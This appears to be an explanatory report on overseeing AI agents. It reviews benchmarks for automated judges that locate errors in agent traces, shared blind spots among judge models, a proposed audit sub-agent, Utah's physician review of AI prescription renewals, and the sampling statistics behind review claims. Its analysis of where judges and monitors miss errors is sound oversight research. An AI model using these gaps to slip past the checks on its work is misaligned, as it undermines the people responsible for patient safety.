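*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which contains logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. A judge has to name the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest error that caused the failure. The best method at the time named the right agent in 53.5% of runs but the right step in only 14.2%.

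The newest scores come from *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026), published in November. Its method works backwards from the final result through the records of agents handing work to each other, so the judge reads fewer irrelevant steps. It found the exact step in 46.7% of runs. On the hardest runs, which come from hand-designed systems and average about 52 steps, the best result in the paper's comparison was 36.2%, from an older method using Claude Sonnet 5.5. The judges received the correct answer to each task, which a clinic would rarely have. Without those answers, the *CoLFA* method found the exact step 23.6% of the time on LongRCA, another benchmark, whose traces average 156 steps.

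*TRAIL* has 148 traces from both successful and failed runs, with 841 marked errors. A model judging the traces must give both the location and the type of each error, and in May 2025 the best model scored 11%. In October 2026, Sanayei and colleagues reported that Sauron, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, found 44% of the errors in research tasks but only 10% in the longer coding tasks. When the same model read each trace in a single pass, it found 22% and 4%. Sauron cost about $5.70 per trace, so it would cost the clinic over $11,000 a month if its traces were similar.

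| Benchmark | Date | What the score counts | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | May 2025 | Failed runs where the judge named the exact step | 14.2% |
| Who&When | November 2026 | The same, from Luo and colleagues | 46.7% |
| LongRCA | November 2026 | The same, on longer traces with no correct answer supplied | 23.6% |
| *TRAIL* | May 2025 | Errors with the right location and type | 11% |
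| *TRAIL* | October 2026 | The same, from Sanayei and colleagues | 44% research, 10% coding |

In May 2026, Madvil and colleagues at the evaluation company Deepchecks reported higher figures for *TRAIL*, 62% on research tasks and 64% on coding tasks. They measured the share of flags that were correct, whereas Sanayei and colleagues measured the share of marked errors that the judge found. A judge that flagged one obvious error and missed nine others would score 100% on the first measure and 10% on the second. The clinic needs both measures because false flags waste the physician's time and missed errors reach patients.

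Madvil and colleagues show that the method can matter more than the model. When GPT-5.4 read each research trace in one go, 29% of the locations it flagged were right. Inside their system, which checks each step separately as well as the whole trace, 82% were right. They also found inconsistent labels in *TRAIL*. When an agent repeatedly sent a malformed request, the annotators sometimes marked the model's step and sometimes the tool's. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may therefore be reasonable disagreements, especially as people often disagree about where a trace first went wrong.

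A judge that is poor at locating errors can still be useful for choosing which traces a person reads. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 60% of the hand-designed runs but the right step in only 7%. Near misses can also help, and *FALAT* (2026) came within five steps of the right one in up to 53% of such runs, though it found the exact step in at most 29%. If a physician is going to read the whole trace anyway, the judge only has to select that trace for her. Showing her only the flagged step would be risky, because the judge usually flags the wrong step on long traces.

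Even when a judge detects errors, they may not reach a person. Zhang and colleagues investigated why their gate was silent and found that the judge had written notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Its rubric covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation. Of the 114 notes about order confirmations or the cart, 113 came with a failing mark for brand voice. These scores had no effect on the gate anyway, since only crashes and a few fixed checks could trigger it. The clinic can test for this by planting a known error and checking whether the trace reaches the physician's queue.

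### An audit agent that must cite its evidence

Ren and colleagues propose an audit sub-agent, a model that does more than flag traces but cannot settle anything itself. Ordinary software keeps the records of each decision, reruns decisions on the same inputs, and compares the trading agent's books with the broker's. The audit sub-agent reads this material, picks out cases, reconstructs timelines and drafts findings. A person in internal audit, or a regulator, signs off on the findings.

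The sub-agent must cite the identifiers of the records behind each finding and rate how strong that evidence is. The trading agent's explanation ranks lowest, and confirmation from an outside party such as a broker ranks above the firm's internal logs. The sub-agent has read-only access and uses a different model family from the agent it examines. Ren and colleagues also want the person to read the cited records rather than rely on the sub-agent's summary, because people tend to defer to a fluent draft.

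At the clinic, a finding might cite the cardiologist's letter, which names spironolactone, and the interaction check, which lists only two drugs. The physician could confirm this in a minute by opening both records, without reading the whole trace. Comparing the trace with the pharmacy's file would also catch prescriptions that the agent logged but the pharmacy never received.

The design is still a proposal. The proposed test is to plant known faults and count how many affected decisions the sub-agent finds. Results from Sauron, which also ties claims to sources, give some idea of what to expect. When Sanayei and colleagues switched off claim checking, Sauron's accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by only 0.03 from 0.96, and its cost fell by 40%. The main benefit of citations may therefore be that a person can check each finding quickly. They help less with errors the sub-agent overlooks,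 because those errors have no citations to check.

### Measuring shared blind spots

A second model used as a judge is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first, but the two often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, particularly those from the same provider. When both models give the same wrong answer, the judge marks it as correct. If the refill agent and its judge both assume that a cardiologist's letter contains no drug changes, the judge will approve the refill.

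Adding judges helps less than one would expect because their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models as judges on about 1,000 items. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, k judges provide roughly as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this is about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

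Using a different model family, as Ren and colleagues suggest, should reduce the overlap but will not remove it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two kinds of judge from different vendors. The clinic also cannot detect the problem by looking for disagreement among models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that when models share a consistent error, their answers do not contradict each other.

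The clinic can measure these blind spots by having two clinicians score a random sample of traces. The sample has to include traces the judge passed, since those contain the errors it missed. The clinicians read each trace separately using the same written criteria, with the judge's scores and comments hidden so that these don't influence them. They resolve their disagreements before anyone compares their results with the judge's. If they find ten errors, and seven are in traces the judge passed, the judge missed about 70% of the errors people could find.

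That last qualification matters because people miss defects too. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators score 80 conversations blind in this way. The annotators agreed on whether there was a defect in 72 of them, but one found 15 defects and the other nine. In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator had caught a real defect that the other had missed. A single reader would therefore make the judge look more accurate than it is by missing some of the same errors. Even two readers will overlook an error that neither thinks to look for, so the clinic could add a few traces with known errors to the sample and see how many the readers find.

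## How did Utah arrange physician review of AI prescription renewals, and what did it find?

Utah was the first US state to let an AI system renew prescriptions. Under the pilot's contract, physicians start by reviewing every renewal before it goes out and are meant to end by reviewing a monthly sample of 5–10%. In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. They probably reviewed every renewal for the whole first year, so the lighter kinds of review remain untested.

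Doctronic, the company running the pilot, charges patients $4 per renewal. It operates in the state's regulatory sandbox, a programme that temporarily lifts certain rules so companies can test new technology.

### The contract's review rules

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the rules for the renewals. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. Patients first prove their identity and upload a photo of their pill bottle or prescription label. Doctronic checks for a newer version of the prescription through Surescripts, a US network for electronic prescriptions. The AI then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests the drug requires. It can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start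 a new one, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The approved list of about 190 drugs includes both lisinopril and spironolactone, so the interaction that the invented clinic's agent missed could also occur here.

In phase one, a physician licensed in Utah reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, prescriptions for the next 1,000 patients go out immediately, and physicians review every decision afterwards. In phase three, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. Doctronic must also analyse escalated cases every quarter and assess the system's performance and clinical outcomes once a year.

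The contract requires physicians in the first two phases to assess whether the renewal was clinically appropriate, whether the AI took an accurate medication history, how well it screened for drug interactions, and how good its symptom assessment and reasoning were. These assessments are more informative than a yes or no, because a physician can approve a renewal and still record that the AI did not ask about new drugs.

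The rules for moving between phases are weaker. Agreement between physicians and the AI is one of the benchmarks, but the contract sets no minimum, so a low rate would not automatically keep the pilot in phase one. For phase three, the contract requires "structured sampling" but does not specify whether the sample must be random or who picks the cases. A monthly review could also come after a patient has finished a 30-day supply.

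Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists, who can see that an AI issued the renewal, can refer it to a Doctronic physician. The system must escalate cases that fall outside clinical guidelines, contain conflicting information or suggest a complication. Cases with a newer prescription at a different dose also go to a physician. Doctronic also promised that a language model judge would screen every patient conversation.

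Each month, Doctronic must report how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. It must send the state redacted excerpts from a random sample of cases and report complaints and any harm it learns of. It also promised to log every decision point and make the log available for review. The contract does not specify who may read the log or how long Doctronic must keep it.

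### 250 patients, or 250 renewals in each drug class?

Published accounts differ on how long phase one lasts. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an analysis first published in JAMA Health Forum, follows the contract and puts it at 250 patients. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) and the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* put it at 250 decisions in each drug class.

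The contract uses a patient count, but the state seems to be running the pilot by drug class. Deseret News (2026) reported in April that Doctronic had to refill at least 250 prescriptions in all nine classes before it could leave phase one. The contract's drug list has nine classes, such as cardiovascular and mental health drugs. The contract lets the state office's director amend the review plan in writing, so the two sides may have tightened the rule after signing.

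The change extends phase one to at least 2,250 renewals, nine times the original number. It also improves the test, because the first 250 patients might mostly have wanted blood-pressure tablets, and their results would have revealed little about how the AI handles blood thinners.

Accounts also conflict about phase two. Dinsmore describes random checks of about 10% of prescriptions immediately after the first 250. The contract requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, and Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits manager, reads it the same way. Dinsmore appears to have skipped phase two, since its figure matches the upper end of the phase three sample.

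### What counts as agreement?

In May, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI escalated the other 28% for reasons such as complications or a need for new lab work, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. Physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate.

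Doctronic has publicly quoted a higher agreement rate, 97%. The 91% figure counts only the first physician's opinion, whereas the 97% figure counts a recommendation as agreed if either of two physicians approved it. Including the escalated cases would change the rate again. For every 1,000 requests, the published percentages work out as follows:

| What counts as agreement | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
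| The first physician approves a recommended renewal | 655 of 720 | 91% |
| Either of two physicians approves it | 698 of 720 | 97% |
| The first physician approves it, or physicians find an escalation appropriate | 848 of 1,000 | 85% |
| Either physician approves it, or physicians find an escalation appropriate | 891 of 1,000 | 89% |

Counting a second opinion this way can only raise the agreement rate. If both physicians had to approve, the rate would be at most 91%.

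The 91% figure is the better headline figure because the 97% figure counts any recommendation that either physician agreed with. If one physician noticed that the AI had overlooked a diuretic and the other didn't, the case would count as agreement, though a safety review should be looking for such cases. The state should therefore examine every split decision. The 97% figure still has some merit. The gap between the two figures implies that the physicians disagreed with each other on at least 6% of recommendations, so even a faultless system would not match one physician every time.

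Including escalations makes the rate harder to interpret. Of every 1,000 requests, the AI escalated about 87 that physicians thought did not need escalation. These escalations take staff time and delay refills, but they are much less dangerous than the 65 renewals that the AI recommended and the first physician rejected. The contract sensibly calls for Doctronic to report agreement on acceptances and denials separately.

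None of these figures measures how often the AI was right. The physicians worked for Doctronic and saw the AI's decision before making their own, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. Doctronic also supplied the early analysis of how serious the disagreements were. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports that about three months into the pilot, the company's ratings ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". The state has since begun an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare.

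When the pilot became public in January, a state spokesperson gave an even higher figure, telling Axios that the AI's prescription recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases, according to Doctronic's data (*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). The figure likely comes from a study described in the contract and co-written by Doctronic's chief executive. In the study's 500 urgent-care consultations, the AI's treatment plans aligned with clinicians' in 99.2% of cases, though their top diagnoses matched in only 81%. Urgent care is a different task from renewing long-term medicines, so the later 91% does not mean that the system got worse.

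### Later data and the current phase

Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 refill requests it received from January to September. The company reported these figures to the state, the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained them, and the radio station KUER published them on 22 October. The Nonalgorithmic newsletter article *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises their report.

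That is about a quarter of requests, far below the 72% in the five-month results. The difference may be because the 72% covers only requests that reached a decision, while the 2,317 includes people who failed the identity check or gave up partway.

The state is now checking Doctronic's results with the help of ten volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor. Nonalgorithmic reports that 13 of the reviewed renewals raised safety concerns and that both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI on them, so they would count as disagreements even under the either-physician rule. Those 13 would be just over 2% of the reviewed renewals if physicians had reviewed 600, and a higher share if they had reviewed fewer.

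Doctronic also says that there have been no adverse events. This is weak evidence that the AI would be safe without physician review, because physicians in phase one can stop a bad renewal before the pharmacy receives it, and the company has to report only the harm it learns about.

The pilot is probably still in phase one. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report, stated that doctors were reviewing all orders and that the company expected to automate refills soon. After the May results, Fierce Healthcare also reported that the pilot was in its first phase. By September, Doctronic had completed too few renewals to reach 250 in more than two of the nine classes. Even if all 2,317 requests counted, they would be enough only if they were spread almost evenly across the classes. One or two common classes may have reached 250. Dinsmore's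 wording would let those classes move on separately, but Deseret News reported that all nine had to qualify.

The contract's first 12 months ended in October 2026. Doctronic started renewing prescriptions only in December 2025, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026), so about two months of the test period passed without renewals. The contract allows one extension of up to a year. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available in late November, which suggests that the state granted the extension.

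### Should Utah have suspended the pilot?

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary, and look for side effects and new drug interactions. It warned that patients might otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board also objected that the state had gone ahead without consulting it.

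The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) declined to suspend the pilot, noting that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal in phase one. It described the pilot as a controlled test of whether the company could use AI safely enough to merit temporary relief from the rules. This reply was reasonable for April, provided the physicians were reading the cases carefully. It is less persuasive for the later phases, especially phase three, when at least 90% of renewals would go unreviewed.

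In its proposal, which is part of the contract, Doctronic disputes the board's description of ordinary refills, arguing that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient or after a standard set of questions. If so, the AI's renewals should be compared with these quick renewals rather than with a careful consultation. But the pilot has no comparison group of ordinary renewals, so a high agreement rate cannot show whether patients are safer or less safe than before.

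The state tightened the pilot. Slides from the State of Utah list third-party validation of Doctronic's data, stronger requirements on health records and continuity of care, changes to the terms of service to clarify liability, and the removal of one drug from the approved list. In the same slides, the state asks a board to help assess how the pilots are performing.

### Missing health records

Researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions raised a different problem in JAMA Internal Medicine in August 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of their article, public documents do not show that the system can access patients' laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," the researchers wrote. Some drugs on the list, including levothyroxine for the thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure, need blood tests for safe use.

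The AI is supposed to ask whether the patient has had the necessary tests, but she may misremember or not know the result. If she takes lisinopril and has a new prescription for spironolactone, the AI might find out only if she mentions it. The contract describes the Surescripts check as a way to find a newer version of the drug she wants to renew and does not describe a search for her other medications.

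Physician review may not fix this. If the physician reads only what the AI collected, she won't see the cardiologist's letter either, and both can agree on an unsafe renewal. Agreement rates cannot detect errors caused by both missing the same information. The volunteer clinicians would have to compare a sample of renewals with the patients' full medical records to find those errors.

The office had considered making record access a condition of the pilot. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), published on 6 May, it weighed the advantages of access against the information US clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. This is a fair way to judge whether the AI is worse than current practice, but if the AI misses a test result showing dangerous potassium levels, the patient is still at risk, even if her own doctor might have missed it too.

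Patients may also struggle to get a record of what happened. Utah's telehealth law requires providers to create and keep medical records and give patients access to them, but the contract exempts Doctronic's AI from that duty. The company can therefore log every decision for its own reviewers without having to give patients a record to show another doctor. Privacy law still applies under the contract, so patients may have other ways to request their data.

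Responsibility is also unclear. A physician can be named as the prescriber on an AI renewal, and the state agreed not to discipline physicians solely for being named if they relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. According to the JAMA Internal Medicine article, Doctronic's terms of service deny any physician–patient relationship, limit damages and require arbitration. Harmed patients keep their legal remedies under the contract, and Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, but the terms could make those remedies hard to use. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) calls the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook".

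### Legion Health's stricter thresholds

Utah's agreement with a second company, Legion Health, covers only maintenance psychiatric drugs, such as antidepressants. Legion's system must transfer patients to a clinician if they ask for one or if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. In a fact sheet comparing the two pilots, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that physicians must review Legion's first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out and agree with more than 98% of the system's decisions. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out and must agree with more than 99%. After that, they review a random sample each month.

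These thresholds allow at most four disagreements in the first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000. Doctronic's first-physician rate of 91% would mean about 22 disagreements in 250 requests, and even its 97% figure would fail Legion's first test. Utah therefore required a result from Legion that Doctronic has not achieved, but the drugs and patients differ, so this doesn't show that Legion's system is better.

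A numerical threshold, which Doctronic's contract lacks, gives the state a clear reason to refuse the next phase. It also gives Legion an incentive to define agreement generously. The fact sheet doesn't specify whether one physician's approval is enough or what happens when two physicians disagree, and these rules could determine whether Legion passes. With a sample of only 250, chance could also affect whether a score near the threshold passes.

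### New pilots and outside evaluators

In October 2026, Utah added three more pilots. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that they cover first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. First prescriptions are a larger step than renewals, because no clinician has already decided that the patient should take the drug.

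One of the new contracts, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and Nolla Health, starts its 12 months only when the company makes its AI available to customers and notifies the state. A late start like Doctronic's would therefore not use up any of that time.

*Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported that the state was bringing in outside evaluators at the same time. The health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have joined the state's effort, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). The office also issued a *Call for Reviewers* (2026) to build a roster of health professionals who can examine proposals.

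According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, approved third-party evaluators will check the clinical and technical details of new proposals. Companies may suggest their own safety benchmarks, but the office and the relevant regulator, advised by clinical reviewers, must approve them before anyone signs a contract. This should help prevent another contract that measures agreement without setting a minimum. Vetting a proposal does not show whether physicians later read the cases properly, so the state will also need people outside the companies to review a sample of completed prescriptions.

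## How many traces must be reviewed to support a claim about errors?

The number of traces to review depends on how low an error rate the organisation wants to claim, and hardly at all on what share of its traces it reads. If a reviewer who misses nothing reads 250 randomly chosen traces and finds no errors, the organisation can claim with 95% confidence that its agent's error rate is below about 1.2%. If the reviewer reads 1,000 and finds none, it can claim a rate below about 0.3%. In practice, reviewers miss errors and agents change, so the organisation can usually defend only a weaker claim.

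### What a clean sample proves

Suppose that a fraction p of refills contain an error. A random trace is clean with probability 1 − p, so n independent traces are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This gives 1.19% for 250 traces and 0.30% for 1,000. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the formula simplifies to p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting operations without complications. In the published series of keyhole operations that Eypasch examined, no patient lost a limb or died because of a major blood vessel injury. The true rate could still have been as high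 as 4 in 1,000 for a large series or 12 in 100 for a small one.

The rule can also be used to choose a sample size. To claim an error rate below 0.5%, the clinic needs to review about 600 traces and find no errors. If the reviewer finds one error in 250 traces, the upper bound rises from 1.2% to 1.9%. The clinic should fix the sample size in advance, because a team that can stop whenever the results look good will tend to underestimate the error rate.

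The size of the pool makes little difference. If the 250 clean traces come from a month of 2,000 refills, at most about 22 of those refills (1.1%) contain errors, at the same level of confidence. If they come from 200,000 refills, at most 1.2% contain errors. The statement "We review 5% of cases" therefore supports almost no claim about errors unless the reader also knows how many cases were reviewed.

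But an upper bound is a poor basis for planning. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious bounds can cause problems in later calculations, and recommends combining the data with what people already know. After 250 clean traces, a clinic that started with no view about the error rate should expect a rate of about 0.4%, or eight errors in 2,000 refills. If it staffed for the 24 errors implied by the bound, it would probably hire too many people.

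The rule of three also assumes random selection, independent cases and a stable system. Cases are not independent if errors come in groups. Suppose the 250 refills belong to 50 patients with five drugs each, and the agent errs on all five whenever a patient's records fail to load. The clinic has then tested only 50 independent cases, and its upper bound on the error rate is 5.8%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes the same problem in reading tests with several questions about one passage.

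### What does Legion's agreement threshold prove?

The Utah Department of Commerce's threshold of more than 98% agreement allows Legion Health at most four disagreements (1.6%) in its first 250 requests.

The Clopper–Pearson or "exact" interval gives the range of true disagreement rates compatible with that result. Its lower end is the rate at which four or more disagreements would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which four or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. *Estimating Instrument Performance* (Lu, 2020) gives the ends as quantiles of the beta distribution, here the 2.5% quantile of Beta(4, 247) and the 97.5% quantile of Beta(5, 246). The interval runs from 0.4% to 4.0%, so the true agreement rate could be from 96.0% to 99.6%. Legion could therefore pass the test with a system whose true agreement rate is well below 98%.

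The textbook formula, which relies on a normal approximation, puts the upper end at 3.2%, but Bowyer and colleagues warn against using it for small samples. In their simulations with 100 cases, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When a sample has no errors, the interval has zero width, as if the error rate were known to be zero. They prefer Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval because the exact interval tends to be too wide. Here the Wilson interval runs from 0.6% to 4.0%, so the conclusion is the same.

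Chance can decide whether a system near the threshold passes. A system with a true disagreement rate of 3% would pass Legion's first test 13% of the time, and one at exactly 2% would pass 44% of the time. A system with a rate of 1% would fail 11% of the time. Lu finds a similar problem in tests of detection instruments. If an instrument is required to detect 95% of targets but passes by detecting at least 17 of 20, one that detects only 80% will pass 41% of the time.

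To show with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below 2%, Legion could have at most one disagreement in 250. But a system with a true rate of 1% would fail that stricter test 71% of the time. The state would need a larger sample to pass good systems reliably and still reject bad ones. Legion's second stage allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000 requests. Nine would give an interval from 0.4% to 1.7%, and only four or fewer would show that the true rate is below the required 1%.

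These calculations treat the first requests as a random sample of later ones, but early users may have simpler prescriptions than patients who come once the service is better known. They also count disagreements between physicians and the system, which may understate errors if physicians tend to defer to it.

### How likely is a sample to include an error?

If a reviewer reads n of an agent's decisions and the agent's error rate is p, the chance that at least one of those decisions is wrong is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For example, if an agent makes 1,000 decisions a month and 1% are wrong, a reviewer who reads 50 has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one error. Reading 100 raises the chance to about 63%, and reading about 300 raises it to 95%.

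Finding rarer errors requires reading far more traces. If an error occurs once in 1,000 decisions, a reviewer who reads 100 traces has less than a 10% chance of seeing one. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 traces, which is every decision the agent makes in three months and would take two and a half years to review at 100 traces a month. If a rare error could kill someone, random sampling is too slow, and the organisation should look for the error with targeted checks, such as software that compares every drug list with recent letters.

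In the final stage of Utah's plan for Doctronic, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. Doctronic completed fewer than 600 renewals in the first nine months of 2026, or at most about 67 a month. At that volume, physicians would review about three to seven renewals a month, or 40 to 80 a year. If 1% of renewals are wrong, they would have a 33–55% chance of seeing at least one error in a year. If they reviewed 80 and found no errors, they could rule out only error rates above about 3.7%. The same percentage would be much more informative if the service grew to thousands of renewals a month, so a contract should set a minimum number of reviews as well as a percentage.

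Planners should also allow for unusable traces. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a reporting guideline, cites a Swedish study that needed 2,000 hospital admissions to estimate a harm rate of about 5% to within one percentage point. The Swedish researchers drew extra records because they expected 10% to be missing or incomplete. Reviewers should investigate unusable traces separately, because a run that crashed halfway may be more likely to contain an error than the run that replaces it in the sample.

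### Reading risky cases more often

A clinic may sensibly read a larger share of its high-risk cases, but it then has to weight the results. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 cases:

| Group | Cases | Read | Errors found | Error rate in those read | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 9,000 | 90 | 1 | 1.1% | 100 |
| High-risk | 1,000 | 500 | 10 | 2.0% | 20 |
| Total | 10,000 | 590 | 11 | 1.9% (misleading) | 120, or 1.2% |

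Each low-risk trace reviewed represents 100 cases, and each high-risk trace represents two. With one error found in the low-risk traces and ten in the high-risk traces, the weighted estimate is (1 × 100 + 10 × 2) / 10,000, or 1.2%. Dividing the 11 errors by the 590 traces reviewed gives a higher figure, 1.9%, because high-risk cases make up 85% of the sample but only 10% of the agent's work.

Even the correct estimate is imprecise, because 100 of the 120 estimated errors are extrapolated from a single low-risk trace. If the reviewer had found no errors in that group, the estimate would have been 0.2%. With two, it would have been 2.2%. The exact interval for one error in 90 traces is 0.03% to 6.0%, or from three to about 540 errors among the low-risk cases. Reading 500 high-risk cases is a good way to catch dangerous errors, but an organisation must read more low-risk cases to estimate the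 overall rate reliably.

Auditors already use this kind of weighting on health data. Arizona's Medicaid agency, AHCCCS, identified 25,393 possible omissions among 903,618 patient encounters, then checked a random sample of 315 by hand. It confirmed 30 of them, or 9.5%. Applying that share to all the possible omissions gives about 2,400 errors, or 0.27% of the encounters. The calculation counts every encounter outside the 25,393 as correct, so the true rate would be higher if the first screening missed any omissions. A clinic that samples only the traces its alerts flag would also underestimate its error rate if the unflagged traces contained errors.

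### When reviewers miss errors

With random sampling, the share of all errors that reviewers catch is review coverage times reviewer sensitivity, so reviewers who read 10% of cases and spot 60% of the errors in them catch 6% of all errors.

Missed errors also weaken the claims that a clean sample supports. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the search was whenever a study reports no harmful events. If reviewers notice a fraction s of errors, the chance that they report an error in a random trace is s × p, and the upper bound becomes:

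p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s, or about 3/(n × s)

| Traces read, with no errors reported | Bound if reviewers notice every error | If they notice 60% | If they notice 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.7% | 19% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

If reviewers catch 60% of errors, the clinic would have to read about 417 clean traces to support a claim that would take 250 if they caught every error. Reviewing fewer traces carefully may therefore provide more evidence for the same reviewer time than skimming many.

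The formula needs a measured value of s, which the clinic can get by planting known errors. Some errors are harder to notice than others, but the formula uses one value of s for all of them. If a physician sees only what the agent collected, her sensitivity to an error caused by a letter the agent missed is close to zero, so no number of clean traces can show that the error is rare. An average sensitivity of 60% would hide this blind spot.

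### Correcting an automated judge with a human sample

A language model judge can score every trace, which removes the sampling problem but adds the judge's own errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how these errors distort the estimated error rate. The share of traces a judge flags equals the true error rate times the judge's sensitivity, plus the share of clean traces times its false-alarm rate. The rival to Sauron described earlier catches 84% of faulty runs and flags 13% of clean ones. A judge with those rates would flag 14.4% of refills when only 2% contain errors.

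If the clinic knows those two rates, it can work backwards with the Rogan–Gladen formula from epidemiology:

error rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

This gives (14.4% − 13%) / (84% − 13%), or 2%. If the clinic had measured the false-alarm rate as 12%, it would have estimated 3.4%, and at 14%, 0.6%. When errors are rare, a small mistake in measuring the judge's false-alarm rate can greatly change the estimate.

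Prediction-powered inference is more direct. People label a small random sample of traces that the judge has also scored, and the clinic subtracts the judge's average overstatement in that sample from the judge's rate on the other traces. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes this as accepting that judges are biased and correcting for it statistically, instead of trying to build a better judge.

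Suppose the clinic wants to know how often the agent's notes omit a current medicine, a fairly common error that usually does no harm. The judge flags 216 of 1,800 notes, or 12%. A physician reads another 200 at random without seeing the judge's labels and finds the omission in 16 (8%). The judge flagged 20 of those 200 (10%), including six false alarms, and missed two real omissions. It overstated the rate in this sample by two percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 12% − 2% = 10%.

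Her 200 notes alone would have given 8%. The corrected figure is higher because the judge flagged a smaller share of notes in her sample than elsewhere, which suggests that her sample happened to have fewer errors than average. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the corrected estimate is unbiased for samples of any size and gives its variance. Here the 95% margin of error is about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 3.8 from the physician's sample alone. She would have had to read about 290 notes to get the same margin without the judge.

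The gain can vanish when errors are rare, because every disagreement between the judge and the physician adds noise. Going by its test results, even Sauron would be wrong on about 2% of the clinic's refills, roughly as many as contain errors, so the simple correction would be no more precise than the physician's sample. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when it is less informative:

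error rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other traces − judge's rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) uses simulations to derive a rule of thumb that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and people's is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. At a 2% error rate, Sauron's test results imply a squared correlation of about 0.47. The rival judge's results imply only 0.08, even though it caught 84% of the faults.

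Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels to report a corrected result. The clinic needs far more, since 15 random refills would contain no errors about 74% of the time. Prediction-powered inference also assumes the human labels are correct, so if the physician misses 40% of errors, the corrected estimate will leave them out too.

### Updates and subgroups

A sample describes the version of the agent that produced it. If the clinic reads 1,000 clean traces, changes the model and reads 50 more clean ones, its bound on the new version's error rate is 5.8%. It could combine the samples and use a bound of 3/1,050 only if the change had no effect on errors, which the new sample is supposed to test. A change to the prompt can matter as much as a new model. For example, an instruction to be brief might lead the agent to skip older letters.

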